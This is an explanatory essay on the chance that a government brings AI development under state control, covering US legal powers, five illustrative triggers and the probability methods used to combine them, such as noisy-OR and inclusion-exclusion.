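# Estimating the Chance That Some Event Brings AI Development Under State Control

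## What counts as state control, and what could trigger it

Private companies build the most capable AI systems of 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Within the law, each company chooses what to train, when to release it and whom to sell it to. Under state control, a government decides whether and when a company develops an AI system and how people use it, regardless of who owns the company.

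People arguing about whether the state will take control of AI development tend to describe specific scenarios, such as the US government stepping in after China pulls ahead or after an AI-assisted attack kills people. Estimating the overall chance requires estimating the probability of each scenario, combining them without counting the same takeover twice, and allowing for scenarios nobody has thought of. The arithmetic is fairly easy, but people first have to agree on what would count as a takeover, which is harder.

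### The range of control

The mildest measure is to require developers to report to the government. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of powerful models to tell the government about their training runs, safety tests and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) traces that order to the information-gathering part of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The order lasted until January 2025.

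The next step is for officials to see a model before the public does. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 article in the Cairo Review, describes a presidential order from that month that sets up a voluntary 30-day window for this and rejects any licensing of models. Restricting release is a stronger form of control. According to the same article, the government temporarily limited access to Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had judged ready for the public. Under compelled production, the next step, a company must fill the government's orders, perhaps on terms it dislikes. Equity stakes, which make the government a shareholder, come next, and government ownership is last. The most complete form of ownership is a single state project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) works through a scenario in which the US government brings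 all development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task) under its direct control.

Ownership is an unreliable measure of state control, because a government can have either one without the other. In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, which is too small to let it run the company. Its "golden share" in US Steel reportedly gives it a permanent say over particular decisions, such as cutting planned investment or moving the company's legal home abroad. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) describes both deals. The government might also gain control without owning anything. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president might use the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a leading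 model. AI companies would still belong to their shareholders but could no longer carry out their main activity. Whether the Act allows this without Congress or the courts is contested.

AI development is under state control if the government, rather than the companies, decides what is trained and released. Requiring companies to report to the government or give it early access to models doesn't meet this test. Neither does temporarily blocking one model, since the company still chooses what to train next. A standing rule that nobody may begin a large training run, or release the resulting model, except on the government's terms would count as state control, even if the companies remained entirely privately owned.

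A government could reach that point gradually, through a series of separate measures that increase its control over privately owned AI companies. In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, called this "soft nationalization". They listed thirteen groups of measures, including limits on training, vetting of customers, control of computing power, rules about staff, security requirements and shareholdings. They expected Washington to combine whichever of these were enough to resolve a given security concern. Outright nationalization would be a last resort, partly because American policymakers like private competition and credit it with the country's lead in AI, and partly because several of the parent companies were worth more than $1 trillion each and had AI research closely tied to the rest of their business.

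These obstacles look large to a government that sees AI as one more industry, but one convinced that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was about to decide the balance of power would probably find the money and legal means to overcome them. Cheng and Katzke answer that even a worried government wants only certain kinds of control, over cyber operations, weapons and what reaches China, and can get them without owning anything. If they are right, the state could take control of AI development even while the forecast probability of government ownership stayed near zero.

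### Legal powers in the United States, and China's alternative

The Defense Production Act has the widest reach of the president's legal tools. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other orders, which it does routinely. It also has much broader language about making companies accept contracts and about allocating materials, services and facilities. Rozenshtein notes that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act can force a company to make something it does not already sell, and retraining a model to remove its safety limits might well count as a new product. The president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Act originally allowed the government to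 requisition property as well, but that power lapsed in June 1953, according to Levin's (2025) testimony to Congress.

Most of the surviving powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, until a stopgap funding law moved the date to December 11 (text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a five-year renewal that would also limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. A forecaster looking several years ahead therefore has to guess which powers the law will grant as well as what a president will want to do.

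The government has three other relevant powers. Export controls let it stop a technology from reaching foreigners, which can come close to a veto on release for a company with customers worldwide. Emergency powers let a president act fast, but courts have enforced limits on them. The Supreme Court found President Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills unlawful, and more recently it struck down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The government can also take property outright if it pays "just compensation", as the Takings Clause of the Constitution's Fifth Amendment requires. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, applied this requirement to a plan to expropriate AI companies. Companies have also argued for broad readings of the clause. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, reported that Elon Musk's xAI called even a California disclosure law an uncompensated taking,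 but a federal court refused to suspend the law.

The government can gain control even on weak legal footing, because a threat can work without a court ever testing it. In Rozenshtein's view, the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in early 2026 only had to be credible enough to change the company's behavior. Consent can also keep a weak legal claim out of court. The legal basis for government shareholdings is unclear, and at a Senate hearing covered by Lawfare, Senator Jack Reed pointed out that the Defense Production Act never mentions equity. But a company that has formally agreed to hand over shares is unlikely to sue, as Harrell observes of Intel. Legal doubt therefore probably lowers the chance of a formal seizure more than the chance of control.

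In China the government has far more leverage over companies and, partly for that reason, less need to seize them. The Cairo Review describes many tools, including Communist Party channels, cybersecurity reviews, registration of models, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power. Beijing also has a reason to hold back, because its AI companies depend on ambitious engineers, commercial customers and open research, and a nationalized lab that lost its best people could fall behind however much computing power the state gave it. The article expects tighter licensing, mandatory access and direct instructions long before any expropriation, which Beijing would save for a company that had become both central and unmanageable. The estimated probability of state ownership in China should therefore be low, but estimating the probability of state control requires first deciding whether the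 present arrangement already qualifies.

### Five triggers and a residual path

A trigger is an event that could prompt a government to take state control of AI development. The following list is illustrative, and a different forecaster could reasonably draw up another:

- **A:** a rival country's breakthrough in AI
- **B:** a serious attack or accident that AI made possible
- **C:** a war involving the United States
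- **D:** an AI company's refusal of a defense demand
- **E:** the financial failure of a leading AI company

All five are events with dates, so people can mostly agree afterwards on whether they happened. They also come from different parts of public life. An analyst of the Chinese AI industry may have thought a lot about A and very little about E, and working through a list makes the analyst give both some thought.

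Rivalry with another country is one argument for a state takeover of AI development. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic weight. In 2024, a US commission on China called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A breakthrough abroad would strengthen the case for such a program, but it would also give the country that fell behind good reason not to disrupt the companies trying to catch up. In one of Cheng and Katzke's scenarios, China leaps ahead in autonomous drone swarms, and they rate the American response as only a medium degree of control.

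A disaster at home would probably shift opinion faster. The Cairo Review counts a catastrophic cyber or biological incident among the few things that could bring outright nationalization. Officials would need to promise that it could not happen again, and taking charge of the models is one way to back that promise. But the government could also take less drastic steps, such as having the model withdrawn, limiting who may use it or making testing compulsory. And if the attackers had used a foreign model, or one that anybody can download, control over American companies would do little to prevent the next attack.

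In June 2026, President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to increase weapon supplies after a war with Iran had run down American stocks, as reported in The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). This case supports both sides of the debate over whether war would bring AI under state control. War does lead presidents to use these powers, but Trump used them to address a shortage of munitions such as interceptor missiles. "A war involving the United States" is a rather loose trigger, because a war with Iran and a war with China over Taiwan would put very different pressure on AI companies. A careful forecaster would say which war the estimate covers.

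The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance resembled Trigger D. Once armed forces rely on a model, they will find it hard to accept a supplier's veto over its use and will start to see compulsion as reasonable. But they can also switch suppliers. According to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act within days and moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which is closer to expelling a supplier than to taking control of one.

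Financial failure differs from the other triggers because the owners might welcome government intervention. In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposed turning both companies into public agencies if investors abandon them, with the research run like a national laboratory and the computing like a water or power utility. The US government has rescued companies before, including by taking stakes in banks and the carmaker GM in 2008 and 2009. But Harrell finds that since the 1950s it has typically taken such stakes as temporary bailouts, planning to hold them only until the crisis passed. A government that plans to sell its stake soon has little reason to take over the research agenda.

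A takeover could also come from a trigger that isn't on the list, or from no single event, if soft measures accumulate until they amount to control. The residual path covers these cases. How much probability to give it is a matter of judgment, but comparing the list with someone else's helps. The Cairo Review names four triggers that could move Washington toward deeper control, and they only partly match the five above.

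| Trigger in the Cairo Review | Where it falls among A to E |
|---|---|
| A model crosses a widely recognized threshold, for example in cyber or biological capability | Residual path, unless a rival built the model (A) or it causes serious harm (B) |
| The government learns too late of a major training run or deployment, or cannot evaluate it | Residual path |
| The military comes to depend on leading models | Not an event in itself, but it makes control likelier after C or D |
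| A geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough | Mostly A |

Half of the article's triggers fall largely in the residual path. In the first of these, an American company announces that its own model is too dangerous for general release. This is not far-fetched, and the Cairo Review describes Anthropic's handling of a model called Mythos as an early version of it. Giving "everything else" a token one percent of the total would therefore be hard to defend. The article's triggers also leave out some of the other paths. War and disaster appear only in a later list of conditions for outright nationalization, and the failure of a company appears in neither list.

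### Putting a number on it

The estimate relies mainly on three terms from probability theory. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 30 percent. This is a marginal probability, the chance of an event with nothing else assumed. Suppose also that the bus is late half the time when it rains. This 50 percent is a conditional probability, the chance of one event given another. The chance that it rains and the bus is late is a joint probability, which we get by multiplying the two: 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, or 15 percent. If the bus is late on one dry day in ten, the chance that tomorrow is dry and the bus is late is 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7 percent. Adding the 15 and 7 percent gives the marginal chance of a late bus, 22 percent.

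The chance of a government takeover given a war is easy to confuse with the chance of a war given a takeover, but the two can differ. When it rains, the bus is late 50 percent of the time, but when the bus is late, the chance that it rained is 15 out of 22, or about 68 percent. Similarly, even if most government takeovers in history had happened in wartime, it would not follow that most wars lead to one.

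For each trigger, the same multiplication applies:

path probability = trigger probability × response probability

The trigger probability is a marginal probability, like the chance of rain. The response probability is the chance that the trigger, if it occurs, causes state control rather than just preceding it. The bus would have been late on some rainy days even without the rain, and a government might likewise take over an AI company during a war because the company had gone bankrupt. That takeover belongs under E, and including it under C as well would count it twice.

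These estimates mean little until the forecaster names a government, a threshold of control and a deadline. The choice of government matters because the United States and China start with very different levels of state control. The threshold can change the answer completely. If a reporting duty counts as control, the United States met the threshold in 2023 and the probability is 100 percent, but full public ownership of a leading company has never happened there. The deadline matters because an event with a steady 2 percent chance each year has about an 18 percent chance of happening within ten years. Prediction markets have to write these terms into their rules before anyone can bet, whereas essay writers can leave them undefined.

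*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay series containing one of the best-known forecasts in this field, argued that the race to AGI would draw in the American national security establishment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) summarizes the prediction as "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". This identifies the government and an approximate deadline, but "some form of" doesn't specify what would count. A large classified contract with a private company might be enough, or it might take a merged national laboratory. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach) checked the series against events up to May 2026 and found that the companies had not merged and that the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. Dubach called the verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2027 and 2028, but it may remain provisional after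 those dates without an agreed threshold.

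## How to combine several triggers into one probability

Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that the US government takes control of AI development by the end of 2029. They estimate how likely each of the five triggers is and how likely each would be to lead to state control if it happened, and they allow 3 percent for everything else. The numbers in this table illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts.

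| Path (illustrative figures) | Trigger probability | Response probability | Path probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a rival country's breakthrough in AI | 25% | 15% | 3.75% |
| B: a serious attack or accident that AI made possible | 40% | 8% | 3.2% |
| C: a war involving the United States | 8% | 35% | 2.8% |
| D: a company's refusal of a defense demand | 30% | 6% | 1.8% |
| E: the financial failure of a leading AI company | 15% | 15% | 2.25% |
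| Residual path | | | 3% |
| Sum | 118% | | 16.8% |

For A, the path probability is 0.25 × 0.15, or 3.75 percent. The residual path has only one number because it has no single trigger.

Researchers have approached other rare government decisions in this way. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) models the total probability by combining 14 interrelated scenarios for how such a war could start. It also lists 60 historical incidents that might have turned into nuclear war. The paper does not put numbers into the model, because that would have taken considerable guesswork. The same caution applies here, since the arithmetic can only combine judgments the forecaster already has.

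### From likely triggers to an unlikely takeover

The trigger probabilities add up to 118 percent. This sum is the expected number of triggers, 1.18 out of five, rather than a probability. It can exceed 100 percent because several triggers can occur in the same three years.

To find the chance of at least one trigger, it is easiest to start with the chance of none. If the triggers are independent, so that learning about one would not change the estimate for another, the chance that all five fail to occur is

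0.75 × 0.60 × 0.92 × 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.246

That leaves a 75 percent chance that at least one trigger occurs. The chance that any of the five brings about state control is only 13.1 percent, because most triggers in this table don't lead to a takeover. If at least one does occur, the chance that any of them leads to state control is about 17 percent.

The triggers also rank differently by how likely they are to happen than by how much they add to the total probability of state control. An AI-enabled disaster is the most likely trigger, but the chance that one happens and leads to state control is lower than the same chance for a rival's breakthrough. War is the least likely trigger, but it adds more to the total than a company's refusal of a defense demand, which is almost four times as likely to happen.

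### Adding the paths without double counting

Two paths can lead to the same takeover. Suppose a rival's breakthrough and a disaster both happen before 2030, and each would have been enough by itself. The country still has only one takeover, but adding 3.75 and 3.2 percent counts it once under A and again under B. The inclusion-exclusion rule takes the overlap out. If A and B now stand for the whole paths (the trigger occurs and is enough to bring about state control), then

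P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the paths are independent, the chance that both lead to state control is 0.0375 × 0.032 = 0.0012, or 0.12 percent, and the chance that at least one does is 3.75 + 3.2 − 0.12 = 6.83 percent.

With a third path, subtracting the overlap of each pair goes slightly too far. A case where all three paths succeed enters the sum three times and then drops out three times, once for each pair, so the rule has to add it back:

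P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

With the illustrative figures this is 9.75 − 0.315 + 0.003, or about 9.44 percent.

For six paths the full formula has 63 terms. If the paths are independent there is a much shorter way, which again starts from the chance that nothing happens:

combined probability = 1 − (1 − 0.0375)(1 − 0.032)(1 − 0.028)(1 − 0.018)(1 − 0.0225)(1 − 0.03) = 15.7%

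The combined probability is only 1.1 percentage points below the plain sum of 16.8 percent, because unlikely events rarely coincide and the sum therefore double counts very little. The gap is much larger when the individual probabilities are high. Six independent paths of 30 percent each add up to 180 percent, but the chance that at least one occurs is 88 percent.

Even if the forecaster doesn't know whether the paths are independent, the combined probability must lie between 3.75 percent, the probability of the most likely path, and 16.8 percent, the sum of all the path probabilities. Mathematicians call the upper limit the union bound. The total would reach it if no two paths ever succeeded together. It would fall to 3.75 percent only if the other paths never succeeded without A, which is hard to believe of a war, a bankruptcy and a rival's breakthrough. Common causes, such as high tension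 with China, make paths coincide more often. This pulls the total below the 15.7 percent that independence would give, as long as the path probabilities already allow for the tension.

A forecaster could also avoid overlap by attributing each takeover to whichever path led to it first. The paths would then be mutually exclusive, and adding their probabilities would give the exact total. But each probability would have to be a little lower, to allow for the chance that another path had already led to a takeover. The figures in the table are instead the chance that a trigger occurs and would be enough by itself, so they need the correction for overlap.

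### The noisy-OR model and its leak

The calculation above uses a model called the noisy-OR gate, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1986. In an ordinary OR gate, a component of digital circuits, any one input switches on the output. In the noisy version, each input does so only some of the time. *Exploiting Structure in Weighted Model Counting Approaches to Probabilistic Inference* (2014) gives an equivalent description, in which a cause always produces its effect unless something inhibits it. Under this description, a war would always lead to state control unless something got in the way, perhaps a court, Congress or a company that was already cooperating. In the illustrative table, something gets in the way of a war's effect 65 percent of the time.

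When several triggers occur, the noisy-OR model multiplies the chances that each one fails to bring about state control, then subtracts the product from 1. If a war and a company's refusal both happen, the chance that at least one of them brings about state control is 1 − (0.65 × 0.94), or 39 percent. The forecaster has to estimate only one number per trigger. Without such a rule, five triggers would require an estimate of the government's response to each of 32 possible combinations.

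*Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013, originally from the 1980s) reports a test of the shortcut on a plant pathologist who advised apple growers. The expert put the chance that a tree keeps growing late in the season at 60 percent after a warm fall alone, 80 percent after late pruning alone and 90 percent after both. The formula gives 91 percent for both, using the two separate answers and a 10 percent chance of late growth with no listed cause. For another symptom, the formula needed five answers instead of 18, and its results differed from the expert's own figures by at most 15 percentage points. This is decent support for the method, but the pathologist had ten years of experience with sick trees, and nobody has comparable experience with governments taking over AI companies.

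The model also has conditions that political events can easily violate. Drużdżel's teaching slides, *"Canonical" Models*, list three: each cause must be able to produce the effect without the others, the causes must work through independent mechanisms, and any causes left out must be independent of those on the list. A defense refusal may well fail the first condition. In peacetime the Pentagon can find another supplier, but during a war officials might see the same refusal as intolerable. Cheng (1997) gives a similar example, a forest fire that needs both a dropped cigarette and dry trees.

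If a war and a refusal together led to state control 70 percent of the time, instead of the 39 percent the model gives, the combined probability would rise from 15.7 to about 16.3 percent. The increase is small because the two triggers, if independent, coincide only 2.4 percent of the time. Still, a takeover that needs both events belongs to neither path, so it should have its own row or a share of the residual path. Otherwise even the upper bound of 16.8 percent could be too low, because it covers only the paths in the table. Woudenberg and van der Gaag (2015) showed that careless use of noisy-OR models can lead to poor results, and ignoring interactions like this one is an obvious way to get them.

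Pearl's basic model also assumes that the effect never occurs without one of the listed causes. Since no list is complete, people who build these models usually add a "leak", the chance that the effect occurs when all the listed causes are absent. In the state-control calculation, the leak is the 3 percent assigned to the residual path. *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (2013) treats the leak as one more cause that is always present. The 3 percent therefore applies whether or not any of the five triggers occurs. For example, a government could accumulate control through soft nationalization even in a year with a war.

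### Turning conditional forecasts into response probabilities

Someone surveying experts about war would most naturally ask, "If the United States goes to war, how likely is state control of AI by the end of 2029?" The answer is a conditional forecast, which is usually higher than the response probability because it includes takeovers that would have happened without the war.

Let c be the conditional forecast, w the response probability, and b the chance that some other path leads to state control. Once the war has happened, state control can come from the war or from another path, so the rule for two overlapping events applies:

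c = w + b − wb

Subtracting b from both sides gives c − b = w(1 − b), and therefore

w = (c − b) / (1 − b)

Suppose experts put the chance of state control given a war at 35 percent, and the other paths have a combined chance of 13 percent, close to their value in the illustrative table. Then w = (0.35 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13) = 0.22 / 0.87, or about 25 percent. We divide by 0.87 because the war can make a difference only in the 87 percent of cases where no other path would have led to state control.

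The forecaster can check the result another way. With an 8 percent chance of war, the overall chance of state control is 35 percent of 8 percent plus 13 percent of the remaining 92 percent, or 14.8 percent. Combining a war path of 0.08 × 0.253 with the other 13 percent gives the same figure.

Entering a conditional forecast in place of a response probability does little harm in one row, but the error grows when it is repeated in every row. If the illustrative response probabilities are right and the paths are independent, the matching conditional forecasts are 25.5 percent for A, 19.9 for B, 43.6 for C, 19.3 for D and 26.7 for E. Putting these figures in the response column would give a combined probability of 27.0 percent instead of 15.7, because every row would count the background chance of a takeover again.

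A negative result from the formula is a warning sign of the opposite mistake. The table gives a company's refusal a response probability of 6 percent. If an expert gave 6 percent as a conditional forecast instead, and the other paths had a 14 percent chance of leading to state control, the formula would produce a negative number. Either the expert believes that a refusal makes state control less likely, or the expert answered a different question from the one the forecaster meant to ask.

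In *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, first published in 2000), Tian and Pearl derive the same formula for the "probability of sufficiency", the chance that a cause would have produced the effect in a case where both were absent. They show that the formula depends on two assumptions. Both are doubtful for wars and governments.

One assumption is that nothing else influences both the trigger and the outcome. In Cheng's example, mothers who breast-feed may be more absent-minded than mothers who don't, but perhaps only because they lose sleep getting up at night. Similarly, a war with China would probably come at a time when the government had other reasons to take over AI companies. The right value for b is then the chance that other paths lead to a takeover in a world where the war has broken out. If that chance is 20 percent rather than 13, the response probability falls from 25 to 19 percent.

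The formula also assumes that the trigger never prevents a takeover. A war might prevent one by persuading officials that disrupting the companies supplying them is too risky. If prevention is possible, Tian and Pearl's results give only a range, which for these figures is 25 to 40 percent. The probability reaches 40 percent only in the odd case where war blocks every takeover that would otherwise have happened and causes every one that does happen. Better records of past wars would not identify the true value within the range, because nobody can observe what the same government would have done without the war. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even incomplete knowledge of how the causes work can narrow such ranges. Forecasters should therefore probably ask experts why they expect a takeover as well as how likely it is.

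### Which inputs move the total

Some of the eleven numbers in the table affect the combined probability far more than others. The next table shows how that probability, which starts at 15.7 percent, responds when one number changes and the rest stay fixed. Halving or doubling a trigger probability has the same effect as halving or doubling the response probability beside it, because the path's probability is the product of the two.

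| Path (illustrative figures) | Total if either number halves | Total if either number doubles | Total if the trigger probability rises 10 points | Total if the response probability rises 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rival's breakthrough | 14.0% | 19.0% | 17.0% | 17.9% |
| B: attack or accident | 14.3% | 18.5% | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| C: war | 14.5% | 18.1% | 18.7% | 16.4% |
| D: defense refusal | 14.9% | 17.2% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
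| E: financial failure | 14.7% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| Residual path (one number) | 14.4% | 18.3% | | |

A trigger's probability matters most when the response probability beside it is high. Raising the chance of war by 10 percentage points adds 3 points to the total, while the same increase in the chance of a defense refusal adds only half a point. The response probability matters most when the trigger is likely. Disasters are fairly likely, so even a small change in the probability of a government response affects the total. A forecaster with little time would do better to study how likely war is and how the US government would respond to an AI-enabled attack than to refine the odds of another dispute between the Pentagon and an AI company.

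None of these changes moves the total by more than the change itself. Henrion proved that when reasoning runs from causes to effects, an error in the probability of a cause can't produce a larger error in the probability of the effect. The error shifts the total by its own size multiplied by the difference between the chance of the outcome with the cause and without it. State control has a 25.5 percent chance if a rival makes a breakthrough and a 12.4 percent chance otherwise, so an error of 10 points in the probability of a breakthrough shifts the total by 1.3 points.

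This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an error of ten points is modest for a trigger at 40 percent but would more than double the estimate for war. Henrion suggests that people's uncertainty is more even when measured in the logarithm of the odds, which for small probabilities is close to measuring it in multiples. By that standard, halving and doubling each estimate is the fairer test, and the rival's breakthrough ranks first because its path is the largest.

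Changing one number at a time also hides the biggest uncertainty. The five response probabilities all depend partly on how willing the forecaster thinks the US government is to take control of private companies. If that judgment is wrong, all five are probably wrong in the same direction. Halving all of them lowers the combined probability to 9.5 percent, and doubling them raises it to 27.0 percent. This range is far wider than the range from changing any single number, and it better reflects the forecaster's uncertainty.

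### How large should the residual path be?

The 3 percent for the residual path has less support than any other number in the table. It also affects the total most directly, since each extra point adds about 0.87 points. If it were 10 percent, the combined probability would be 21.8 percent.

One way to estimate the residual path is to ask forecasters for the total probability before they see the list, then work out how much the listed triggers leave unexplained. Suppose a forecaster's direct answer is 17 percent, while the five triggers combine to 13.1 percent. Removing the overlap as before, the residual path is (0.17 − 0.131) / (1 − 0.131), or about 4.5 percent. The drawback is that this relies on the direct answer, which the table was supposed to improve on. That answer may also be too low, because people tend to overlook causes that nobody has mentioned to them.

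A 2022 forecasting tournament shows how much of a total probability named causes can leave unexplained. Hadshar and the tournament's organizer, the Forecasting Research Institute, report forecasts by "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-range questions. The superforecasters' median forecast for human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 1 percent, but their medians for the named causes (AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural events) add up to only about 0.47 percent. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the total was 9.05 percent and the named causes add up to about 7.98 percent. Unnamed causes therefore made up more than half of the total for extinction and about an eighth for catastrophe. These gaps are rough, because medians of separate questions need not add up and the organizers asked about pathogens in a later survey.

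The philosopher Toby Ord gave the unknown an even larger role in *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's long-term future. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made causes, compared with 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a generally admiring review, called the figure for unforeseen risks surprisingly high compared with his others. A smaller share for the unknown seems reasonable in a forecast to the end of 2029, because about three years leaves much less time than a century for technologies that nobody has imagined yet.

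In the illustrative table, the residual path makes up about 18 percent of the sum, or roughly 1 percentage point a year. This may be too low, since half of the triggers in the Cairo Review's list fell largely outside the five. If half of the probability did as well, the residual path would be 13.8 percent and the combined probability about 25 percent. That residual is probably too high, because a count of triggers ignores how likely each one is. Another check is to imagine that 2029 has ended without any of the five triggers and estimate how likely state control would be in that world. This estimate may be somewhat low, because without a war, a disaster or a rival's breakthrough, officials would have fewer reasons of any kind to intervene.

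Any probability for the residual path is a guess, but leaving the path out sets it at zero, which is a worse guess because it assumes that the five triggers cover every possible way for the government to take control. The response probabilities are guesses too, though people can at least argue about them by looking at how presidents have reacted to wars and bankruptcies. Nobody can look up how presidents react to something that isn't on the list. Baum and colleagues avoided the problem by giving no numbers, which is a respectable choice but leaves the reader without an estimate.

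A forecaster who wants a total can publish its two parts separately, here 13.1 percent for the listed triggers and 3 percent for all others. A reader who thinks 1 percent is enough for the others can then recalculate the total as 13.9 percent.

Adding triggers to the list also tests the guess for the residual path. Suppose the forecaster later thinks of a sixth trigger, an American company announcing that its own model is too dangerous to release, and gives it a 20 percent chance of happening and a 5 percent chance of bringing about state control if it does. That path has a probability of 1 percent and was already included in the residual path, so the residual path should shrink from 3 to 2 percent and the total should stay at 15.7 percent. If the forecaster keeps thinking of new triggers and is unwilling to subtract their probabilities from the residual path, the original 3 percent was too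 small.

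## Triggers that overlap, share causes or follow one another

The 15.7 percent figure assumes that every row of the illustrative table is a separate path, and that news about one path would not change the estimate for another. But one trigger can lead to another, and two can share a cause. A breakthrough in China could lead the Pentagon to demand something that an American company then refuses, and hostility between the two countries could make both a war and a government takeover more likely. A forecaster has to remove duplicates before combining the paths, and then estimate how strongly the remaining paths are correlated.

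### Three kinds of double counting

The simplest mistake is to list one event under two names. Suppose a forecaster adds a sixth row to the table, "a Chinese model overtakes the best American one", and gives it the same 25 and 15 percent as the rival's breakthrough in row A. The combined probability rises from 15.7 to 18.8 percent, though nothing about the world has changed. The independence formula doesn't prevent this, because it corrects for the chance of two different paths both succeeding, and here there is only one path. Merging the two rows fixes the error.

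Partial overlaps are harder to notice. If a foreign government used AI to shut down part of the American power grid, some people would call it an attack (B) and others an act of war (C). Anyone who considers this scenario when estimating both rows will count it twice. A written rule is enough to prevent this, for example that an attack by a foreign state belongs to C if American forces retaliate and to B if they don't. Merging B and C would go too far, since most wars start in other ways.

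Double counting also happens when one trigger causes another. Suppose a rival's breakthrough alarms the Pentagon, which demands more from an AI company, and the company's refusal leads the government to take control. The forecaster could count this takeover under A, the breakthrough that started it, or under D, the refusal that came just before it. If a third of path D's probability comes from cases that begin with trigger A, and the forecaster has already counted those cases in A's response probability, path D should fall from 1.8 to 1.2 percent. The sum of the paths then falls from 16.8 to 16.2 percent, and the combined probability from 15.7 to 15.2 percent.

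The remedy is to model the chain step by step. Suppose the breakthrough has a 25 percent chance of happening, a breakthrough has a 40 percent chance of provoking a refusal, and that refusal has a 6 percent chance of bringing about state control. The chain's probability is then 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.06, or 0.6 percent, which is the third of path D in question. The forecaster can count the chain under A and reserve D for refusals with other causes. Or the chain can go under D, in which case A's response probability should drop from 15 to 12.6 percent. The sum is 16.2 percent either way. A forecaster who overcorrects, counting only direct responses under A and only refusals unconnected to a breakthrough under D, omits the chain and gets 15.6 percent.

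The last kind of double counting is crediting one takeover to two unrelated triggers, such as a war and a bankruptcy in the same year. The independence formula already removes this overlap from the total. A forecaster who also wants the rows to add up to the total can assign each takeover to the first sufficient trigger. If a war starts in March and the government takes control in April, a bankruptcy in June gets no credit. A refusal in January also gets none if the Pentagon dealt with it by switching suppliers, because the refusal wasn't sufficient. Mutually exclusive scenarios, like those in a 2025 expert workshop, avoid the problem because only one can come true.

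### When one condition affects every path

Removing duplicates does not make the remaining paths independent. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that tension between the United States and China is high throughout the period, and that high tension multiplies every path's probability by 2.5. To keep each path's average probability unchanged, a calm period has to multiply it by about 0.36, since 0.30 × 2.5 + 0.70 × 0.357 = 1. The paths are independent within each condition, so the formula for combining them still works there.

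| Path (illustrative figures) | High tension | Calm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rival's breakthrough | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.75% |
| B: attack or accident | 8.0% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| C: war | 7.0% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| D: defense refusal | 4.5% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| E: financial failure | 5.6% | 0.8% | 2.25% |
| Residual path | 7.5% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Combined probability | 35.4% | 5.9% | 14.7% |

The combined probability is about 35 percent under tension and 6 percent in calm. Weighting these by the chance of each condition gives 14.7 percent, one point below the 15.7 percent for independent paths. The total is lower because successful paths more often occur together in tense years, and once one path has led to state control, a second or third adds nothing. Even if takeovers were impossible in calm and tension multiplied each path's probability by 3.3, the total would be 13.4 percent.

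Dependence matters more when there are many paths or the paths are likely. Ten paths of 10 percent each have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one takeover if they are independent, but only a 10 percent chance if they always coincide. The moderate tension in the table would lower the combined chance for the ten paths from 65 to about 50 percent. The six paths in the illustrative table are so unlikely that the same tension lowers their combined chance by no more than one percentage point.

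Some triggers make others less likely. *Risk Assessment*, a textbook, calls this negative dependence, whereas tension creates positive dependence. For example, an AI company close to bankruptcy would be less likely to refuse a defense demand because it would badly need government contracts. Negative dependence raises the total because the paths coincide less often, but the total can't exceed the plain sum of 16.8 percent.

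Shared causes are worth modeling even when they move the total by only a single point, because they determine how a forecaster should update on news. Someone who learns that tension is high should raise the estimate from 14.7 to 35 percent. News of a trigger is also evidence about tension. Suppose tension affects path C only by making war more likely, so that the chance of war is 20 percent under high tension and about 3 percent in calm. Of the 8 percent overall chance of war, 6 points then come from tense periods, so if a war breaks out, the probability of high tension rises from 30 to 75 percent. The chance that one of the other paths leads to state control roughly doubles, from 12.6 to 24.1 percent. A forecaster who treated the paths as independent would have kept that chance at 13.2 percent.

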